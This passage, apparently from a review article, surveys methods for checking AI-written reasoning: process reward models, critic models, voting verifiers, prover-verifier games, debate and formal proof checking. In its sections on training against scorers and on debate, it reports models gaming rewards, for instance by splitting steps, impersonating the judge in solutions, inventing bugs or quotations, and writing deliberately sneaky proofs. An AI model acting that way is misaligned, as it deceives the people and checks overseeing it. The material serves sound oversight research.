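ProcessBench gives one score for all kinds of error. PRMBench, which Song and colleagues released in 2025, tests nine abilities separately, including whether a scorer notices redundant steps, circular reasoning, missing prerequisites and deceptive steps, and whether it accepts different valid solutions to the same problem.

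GPRM-14B scored 99.5 on accepting different valid solutions. Its lowest scores were 64.8 for circular reasoning and 65.9 for missing prerequisites. Checking each line's algebra may not reveal either fault, as with the olympiad proof that left out a necessary remark.

The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. o1-mini was 12 points ahead of GPRM-14B on ProcessBench but had a lower overall score on PRMBench (68.8 against 74.6). Lee and colleagues found that the choice of labels affected PRMBench scores too. A model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 38.8, while one trained on their probability-based labels scored 58.8.

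### Too late is worse than too early

Developers also use process reward models to train other models. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a chain of reasoning with a wrong answer gets no reward, even if most of its steps are correct. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead give a partial reward for the steps before the first error.

Suppose a chain has eight steps and the first error is in step 5. If the scorer picks step 3, training rewards steps 1 and 2, which are both correct. If it picks step 7, training also rewards the error in step 5 and step 6, which builds on it, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the error. If the scorer finds no error in a chain with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues give no reward, so missing the error entirely does less harm than placing it too late.

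With an early guess, steps 3 and 4 earn no reward even though they are correct, and training may discourage them. But training on final answers alone would have treated them the same way, so the early guess loses only part of the new method's benefit.

Developers can reduce late guesses by raising the threshold below which a score counts as an error. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers.

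| Threshold | Right step | Too early | Too late | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.5% | 34.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

They chose 0.8, which halves the share of late guesses compared with 0.5 and finds the right step slightly more often. F1 would not show the drop in late guesses, because it scores a guess one step late the same as a guess one step early.

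Three small models trained with this method each averaged 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher on eight mathematics tests than when they were rewarded for final answers alone. Adding the scorer's average step score to the reward gave worse results than rewarding final answers alone for all three models. A scorer may therefore be reliable enough to locate an error even if its scores are a poor target for training.

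Liu and colleagues also claim that a model can recover from a failed attempt by continuing from its correct prefix, the steps before the first error. On 8 of 30 competition questions, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from such a prefix. The comparison is uneven because the model got 32 more attempts from each prefix, up to 1,024 per question.

### Longer arguments and other subjects

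Solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps, and fewer than one in ten has 15 or more. A longer argument gives a scorer more chances to go wrong. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will pass a sound eight-step solution 92 percent of the time but a sound 100-step solution only 37 percent of the time.

The same effect appears in shorter chains. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* tested models on 100 artificial logic chains of seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1 percent of the steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5 percent of the chains. The paper treats this gap as evidence that locating the first error is a separate skill from classifying steps. Compounding could explain the gap just as well, since a model with 94.1 percent accuracy per step would classify three steps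 in a row correctly about 83 percent of the time (0.941³).

Researchers have also tested process reward models outside mathematics. Zhang and colleagues applied GPRM-14B to records of AI agents doing simulated household tasks, shopping online or answering research questions. Without any training on such records, it found the earliest error in 54 percent of them. GPT-4.1 found it in 28 percent with a direct prompt and 45 percent with a specialised debugging method. However, Pisano and Navigli cite Molfese and colleagues (2026), who found that leading process reward models generalise poorly to subjects other than mathematics, especially commonsense reasoning.

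Research proofs add another difficulty, because the text alone may not show that a step is wrong. To fault the rejected proof about the random curve, for example, a scorer would need to already know the theorem it misquotes. It is also less clear what counts as the first error when expert referees can't easily agree on whether a gap is repairable or fatal, as with the matroid proof. High scores on short competition solutions are therefore weak evidence that a scorer will work on research proofs.

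### Chains optimised against the scorer

The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that were not trained to get high scores from a process reward model. When developers use a process reward model to train a model, or even just to pick the highest-scoring of several solutions, they select for errors that the reward model misses.

Jia and colleagues used six scorers, including their own, to choose among solutions by a small Mistral model. Most gave better results with 64 solutions to choose from than with 8. With one scorer, however, accuracy fell from 19.0 to 17.6 percent, while a majority vote among the answers improved from 18.2 to 22.8 percent. The fall is only seven questions out of 500, but a reliable scorer should have improved with more solutions to choose from.

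A scorer with a better ProcessBench score does not necessarily pick better solutions either. Gadetsky and colleagues had several scorers each pick the best of eight solutions. One trained on continuations and another trained on human labels both achieved an average accuracy of 60.4 percent, although their average ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 56.5, respectively. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 69.1 percent. Evidently, a scorer can pick a solution with the right answer without being able to find the exact step where another one fails.

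Training is a harder test of the scorer because the model can learn to exploit its flaws. Liu and colleagues at first rewarded every step before the first error, and the model learned to divide its work into many tiny steps. A large step containing an error gets no reward, but if the model splits it up, the correct pieces before the error do. The researchers greatly reduced this splitting by withholding the reward from the last part of each correct prefix.

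The scorer seems to have remained fairly accurate on chains from training. The researchers compared its verdicts on 300 of these chains with those of OpenAI's o1 model. The two agreed on the first error in 60.3 percent of cases, close to the 63.2 percent agreement with human labels on ProcessBench. However, o1 can be wrong too, and the researchers used the scorer only to locate errors, not to train the model directly to maximise the scores.

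Gadetsky and colleagues trained models directly on such scores, and the results depended heavily on the scorer. With a scorer trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit the scores within 50 rounds of training, and its reasoning was soon too poor to evaluate. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to do so only after several hundred rounds. With the unsupervised scorer, both models finished training with no sign of this problem, and the smaller one ended up about 4 percentage points more accurate than when it trained on final answers.

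A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit both scorers before training ended. The researchers have not fully explained why the unsupervised scorer held up better than the other. It is weaker than the best supervised scorers at finding errors in ProcessBench, so a developer can't use that benchmark to predict which scorer will hold up during training.

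## Critic models that write out the objection

A process reward model may give a step a score of 0.3, but the score doesn't show what is wrong. A critic model writes its objection in words, which a person or another model can check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give the example of a function that should open files only in the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's version checked whether a file's path started with the folder's path. The critic objected that someone could get round this by giving another folder a similar name. A reader can check this objection, because /safedir-old/passwords also starts with /safedir.

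*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", whatever a checker needs to evaluate the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. It also counts as a critique the objection that an answer leaves out too much to be checked with reasonable effort. That would cover a proof that gives too little detail for its hardest step.

### Helping people find flaws

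Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. People looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. They found about 50 percent more flaws with the critiques.

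Some of the extra flaws might have been false objections that people accepted. To test this, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw that the writer recorded. Readers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with the critiques, which is still less than half. The writers judged 73 percent of the unaided objections valid and 71 percent of the aided ones, so the critiques barely changed the share of invalid objections. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not put into words, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models.

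Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether models could find a mistake and whether they could correct it. They collected 2,186 reasoning chains on five simple tasks. In one chain, a model sorting four words dropped "hypochlorite" in its fourth step but included it in the final answer, which was correct. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9 percent of the chains.

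The researchers then cut each flawed chain off just before the mistake and had the model that wrote it try a different step. On puzzles about shuffled objects, this corrected 44 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 20 percent when they cut the chain at a random step. The model could often correct a mistake once it was shown where the mistake was. Later models locate errors better, as the ProcessBench scores show, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to find errors in students' solutions, even when given the reference solution.

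### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code. People find it hard to rate a critique that makes an obscure claim, so the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which critiques identified the bug because they had inserted it themselves.

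Human reviewers from the same pool had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. People preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63 percent of the time for naturally occurring bugs. The natural bugs were typically easier for people, since a reviewer had already caught each one.

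The models also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. To control the balance, the researchers generated many critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus leads to longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms. Human reviewers who could edit or delete CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs.

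CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it raised a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that low only 6 percent of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had objected to, and reading an objection may have made reviewers harsher.

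### Checking the criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor faults) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, its reward depended on how close its score, s′, was to a mathematician's score, s:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the problems in a critique exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average quality rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so part of the rise may only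 mean that the verifier had learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Checking an objection is easier than finding one, so the researchers used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked them. Each proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or 1 if no critique contained a genuine problem. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human experts. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but if every critique missed an error, the flawed proof would have been labeled sound in the training data.

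The model that wrote the proofs was also trained to criticise them. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The training reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for accurate self-criticism. A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0, while the same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1.

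The verifier's instructions forbid full marks for a proof that relies on a published result without proving it. This rule would have penalised the proof that misquoted the theorem about the random curve, but it would also penalise many sound research proofs.

### One objection is enough

Developers often run a critic several times on the same proof. A majority vote rarely helps with subtle errors, because if a critic notices an error once in five attempts, most of its votes will usually be to approve the proof. If one objection is enough to reject the proof, eight independent attempts will catch the same error 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸).

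In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this stricter rule. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, it lowered GPT-5-mini's miss rate from about 34 percent with a single check to 18 percent, but raised the share of correct solutions rejected from 8 to 15 percent.

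The researchers then read a sample of the objections to solutions that human graders had marked as correct.

| Critic | Serious error the graders missed | Minor fault | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the stronger models' apparent false alarms were therefore mistakes in the gold labels, while the small Qwen model mostly raised unfounded objections. The researchers classified the objections themselves, and the result favours their method. But *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also found that a strong critic rarely made up errors. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, 51 of which contained an unjustified leap in logic.

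*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. When they endorsed a wrong answer, they had nearly always accepted its framing of the problem instead of checking it.

### What unanimity costs

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. In tests with a single version, the system tried to verify each proof 64 times. It discarded attempts without a readable score and accepted the proof only if at least 60 remained and all of them scored it as correct. False alarms add up over 64 attempts as they do over the steps of a long proof, so a verifier that wrongly faults a sound proof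 in 1 percent of independent attempts would reject it 47 percent of the time.

The competition system used 16 judgments, eight from each of two versions, and also required unanimity. The researchers tested this rule and looser ones on 300 proofs. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 provided the gold labels.

| Favourable judgments needed | Miss rate | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
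| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The sample contained an unusual number of difficult proofs with high scores, so the rates would differ on other proofs. Requiring unanimity kept out almost every flawed proof in this sample but also rejected four out of five sound ones. This was reasonable for this system because accepting a flawed proof ended the search, while a rejected proof could still be revised or submitted later. A teacher marking a single proof would need a different balance between these two errors.

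### Why repeated votes are not independent

The jury gave 0 to one proof that passed all 16 judgments. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. The third version of Nemotron also approved it in all eight judgments. Repeating the judgment did not correct the mistake, as was also the case when Kimi K2.5 graded the same olympiad solutions 16 times.

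A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

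*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.53, 64 judges would be worth only 1.9 independent votes. Using models from different families lowers the correlation but does not make the votes independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), unanimous agreement among ten models provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. None of these three studies concerned proofs, where the correlations may differ.

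*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such averages don't show where an extra check can change the outcome. In the Nemotron results, for example, the version trained on worked examples accepted eight flawed proofs on its own. Adding the version trained by reinforcement learning removed six of them, while adding the original version removed only two.

A critic can also become more lenient after it has seen earlier drafts. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that, on one problem in First Proof's second batch, a critic with access to the earlier discussion accepted seven intermediate versions of an incomplete solution, while a critic without that access rejected all seven. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) also found this tendency.

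A critic that takes a fresh look at a proof can still misjudge it. ProofCouncil's critic accepted the matroid proof that the human referees later rejected. When the developers gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. On another problem, ProofCouncil's critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees judged correct but in need of minor revisions.

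### Missing verdicts recorded as rejections

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing system on an open problem about how much of a conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Each proof needed approval from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models reviewed 12 attempts and never unanimously approved one, which looks like careful checking.

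In 10 of the 12 cases, however, Claude had given no usable verdict. Eight times the system got no output it could read, and twice the request to Claude returned an API error. The system recorded all ten as rejections. Because a single rejection was enough to reject a proof, the system could not have accepted even a perfect proof in those cases. Nothing alerted the researchers during the runs. Refusing to accept an unchecked proof is sensible, but recording "rejected" and "no verdict" separately would have exposed the fault.

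The combined verdict hid three cases in which Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected. Each attempt claimed to solve the problem, so a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. No expert checked those attempts, and the experiment can't show whether a second opinion from Gemini would have worked as well as GPT's.

The system also searched the critiques for results that later attempts could reuse, and 24 of the 93 lemmas it saved came from them. One corrected the arithmetic of a rejected proof: balancing two expressions "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8". The library did not record that this lemma came from a refutation, so a model that retrieved it later would have had no reason to doubt that it was an established result.

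## Making arguments easier to check

Scorers and critics work with whatever argument a model writes. Developers can also get models to write arguments whose flaws are easier to find. They can train a model to write for a weaker reader, have it argue against an opponent, or require its arguments to be in a form that software can check.

### Training against a weaker reader

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. Paid evaluators, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones before the training. Afterwards they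 were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

The researchers wanted legible solutions, which a reader can follow well enough to notice any mistake. They set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover should always aim for a high score, but its prompt determines whether its solution should be correct (the "helpful" role) or wrong (the "sneaky" role).

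Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against this verifier until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's right ones.

Both models return to their original state before the next round. Only the verifier's examples change, and they include more and more of the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, a model can keep exploiting the same weakness in a fixed reward model.

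The prover's reward depends on both the verifier's score and whether the answer is right. If a solution scores 0.4 above its batch average and its answer is right, the helpful prover gets 0.4 and the sneaky prover gets −0.4. If the answer is wrong, the signs are reversed. A solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role. Training went worse when the researchers gave the answer's correctness priority over the verifier's score. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics.

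Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. Early wrong solutions often contained several obvious errors. When GPT-4 rated later ones piece by piece, the average rating was higher, but the worst piece still rated very low. The sneaky prover was learning to write solutions that were sound except for one bad step. In one solution, it turned the words of the problem into the wrong equation.

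The human evaluators also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before this training, and they were correct much more often. The evaluators became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that arguments that fool a small model also fool people in a hurry. However, that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

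The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on right answers, a gap known as the "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate this gap, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve problems and another to translate the solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translator explains an existing solution, so its explanation could be easy to check without being faithful.

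The method also depends on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. When the verifier was trained with only a ten-thousandth, the method's training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

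This training discourages errors that lead to wrong answers, but not invalid steps that happen to lead to right ones, because Kirchner and colleagues judged solutions only by their final answers. The training also requires problems with known answers, and they tested it on only one fairly easy set of problems.

### An opponent who can't find the flaw

Even when a solution is legible, the reader still has to find any error alone. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model argues against the first in front of a weaker judge. The exchanges are meant to narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it.

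*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function's steps, and the opponent disputes a step that relies on a shared code library. The first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library, so the judge only has to check the version number.

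The dispute narrows this way only if the opponent knows where the flaw is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose a debater claims that 8633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, so the debater divides that range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can refute this by trying each number until it reaches 89, since 89 × 97 = 8633. But if the number is the product of two randomly chosen primes with hundreds of digits each, no known method can find a factor in a reasonable time. A fast test can still show that the number is not prime without revealing a factor, so both debaters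 know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

If the debater divides the chosen part into ten each round, an opponent who guesses at random will pick the part containing the false claim six rounds in a row in one debate out of a million.

In this case, the judge could settle the question with the fast test. Most questions have no such test, and the judge can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an objection, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

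### Asking for probabilities instead

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate and labels it too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimates. The prover gets a larger reward the further off an estimate was, as long as it labeled the estimate correctly.

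In the prime number example, the estimator can give a 100 percent chance that one of the ten parts contains a factor and still give each part a 90 percent chance of containing none. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will usually pick a part without one, where the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If it hides the factor again in the next round, the estimates will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gets almost no reward for an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

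An honest prover also has to be able to win, and this requires two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, so that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being changed, stability means that

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if ten of those 40 turn out to be wrong. If ten of the 40 were overturned at random, each would have a one-in-four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all hold. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 1 percent chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is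 100.

This difference affects how many debates training requires. Ignoring constant factors, developers need about ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 64 debates for arguments like the first and a million for arguments like the second. A chain of reasoning that one hidden error can ruin is more like the second.

If an argument is less stable than the protocol allows for, an honest prover can lose with a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting false arguments, since the protocol can't distinguish sound arguments from false ones in such cases. They suggest that future versions might require formal proofs for mathematical claims and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

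Their result is a theorem that they have not tested by training models. It concerns average rewards, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question. It also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody would have for a hard question, so training would have to find it some other way. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim per step, so the guarantee is useful only when each step has few subclaims.

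The theorem had a hidden error in an earlier version of the paper. The researchers had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and three of them later found and corrected the mistake.

### What debate changed in training

A simpler form of debate can help a weak judge in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. Without debate, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour. With debate, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. If the solver earned r, the critic earned 1 − r.

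Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 percent through training, nearly all of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver did not develop these tricks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

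The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent. The gain from debate is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

The critic learned to raise useful objections, such as pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely later, because it got no reward for agreeing. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This left less room to explain a subtle error.

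When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy back almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) also found critics winning with spurious objections in a similar experiment.

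Having the solver write numbered steps of limited length, without a critic, did not help. Its accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and then fell quickly.

Debate of this kind does little to catch a flawed derivation that reaches the right answer. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a critic that correctly identified an invalid step should still lose if the answer was right. Even when the answer is wrong, finding an invalid step doesn't prove that it is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether debate made the reasoning more valid.

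### Proofs that software can check

In a formal proof, the writer states the theorem and every step in a precise language, such as Lean. A program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules. The false proof that 2 = 1 would fail at the line that divides by a − b, because the rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero. However confident the wording, the kernel would also reject a proof that omits a case or applies a theorem without showing that its conditions hold.

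Jiang and colleagues explain in *From Solvers to Research* that when the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the system's logic and axioms, given a particular version of its library of definitions and theorems. A formal statement that differs from the intended one is misformalised, and even a flawless proof of it does not establish the intended statement.

For example, the unproved twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Someone might formalise it as "for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n that differ by at most 2". This version allows p and q to be the same prime, which is easy to miss. It therefore follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. A kernel would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think the conjecture had been proved.

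Misformalised statements are common even in collections that specialists maintain. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report that FormalConjectures, a public repository made up mainly of open problems, contained 3,604 formalised statements on 2 October 2026. By then, its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misformalisations, or about one for every seven statements. The proportion of statements with errors could be lower or higher, because one statement may have needed several corrections and others may contain mistakes that nobody has found.

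Browning and colleagues' own dataset shows more clearly how often careful people make such mistakes. Over ten months, they formalised by hand the main results of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal and reviewed each formalisation in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 formalisations (22 percent). The researchers confirmed and corrected these mistakes, and nobody has found another since the dataset's release.

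In seven other cases, the audit found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In one theorem, the upper limit on a positive quantity is a multiple of log ℓ. That limit is zero when ℓ is 1, so the theorem is false without the unstated condition that ℓ is at least 2. Human readers supply such conditions without noticing, but a formal statement has to include them.

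A reader of a formal proof therefore has to check the statement and the definitions it uses, rather than the steps. These are usually much shorter than the proof, though the 11 mistakes show that they still need careful reading. An unexpectedly easy proof can be a warning sign, and the researchers told the models that a simple proof or disproof of a formalised theorem would be a good way to expose a mistake in it.

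Formal checking is also unavailable for much of mathematics. The researchers chose the 50 papers from 207 that the journal had published since 2020, mostly picking those with the easiest statements. They say that in several fields it is often essentially impossible even to state current theorems in Lean, because its library lacks the definitions.

### Formal structure in ordinary language

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use the structure of a formal proof but keep the text in ordinary language. A language model rewrites a proof as a set of short blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument linking them. The same model can compare the new version with the original and fix any differences. It then checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results the block uses are correct. Finally, it combines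 the objections into a verdict.

The method exposes cases where a proof relies on a stronger claim than the one it established earlier. In a solution to an olympiad problem, an earlier result showed that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The two passages were far apart in the original solution, but the rewritten proof repeated the exact wording of the earlier result in the same block as the faulty step, and the model detected the mismatch.

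Each block must also list the results it uses, and these dependencies must not form a loop. This makes circular arguments easier to detect, which was one of the tasks process reward models did worst. For research proofs, the researchers added a check that the rewritten theorem matches the problem, to catch solutions that answer a different question.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on First Proof's second batch of research problems, for which specialists refereed AI proofs. They excluded one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 3 sound proofs and 13 flawed ones, which contained 24 errors in total. GPT-5.5 had to quote each faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it, so an objection for the wrong reason did not count.

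| | Ordinary proof | Pseudo-formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Referees' errors found in one run | 54% | 66% |
| Objections that matched a referee's | 76% | 77% |

The difference is about three of the 24 errors. Repeating the check raised the share found with pseudo-formal proofs to 71 percent, which left about seven errors undetected, but hardly changed the result for ordinary proofs.

The test also relied heavily on one model, GPT-5.5, which compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports, looked for them in the proofs, and decided which objections matched. Leaving out proofs the referees disagreed about probably made the task easier. One of the researchers, Abouzaid, is also an organiser of First Proof.

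Larger tests with GPT-5.4 mini also favoured the method, but the model still missed many errors. The researchers collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later acknowledged a total of 109 errors. After eight runs, the model had missed about 40 percent of these errors with either kind of proof. It also raised several objections per paper that matched none of the acknowledged errors, though some of these objections may have been valid.

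Unlike a kernel, a language model can accept a block that contains an invalid step. Rewriting the proof can also add or remove an error, and the comparison with the original may not catch the change. A false result from outside the proof is even harder to catch, because the block that relies on it can be valid if the model accepts that result. In the First Proof test, the researchers therefore told GPT-5.5 to check that the proof used every cited result correctly, and let it search the web. For example, the proof about the random curve would pass a block-by-block check unless the model looked up the theorem that the proof misquotes.
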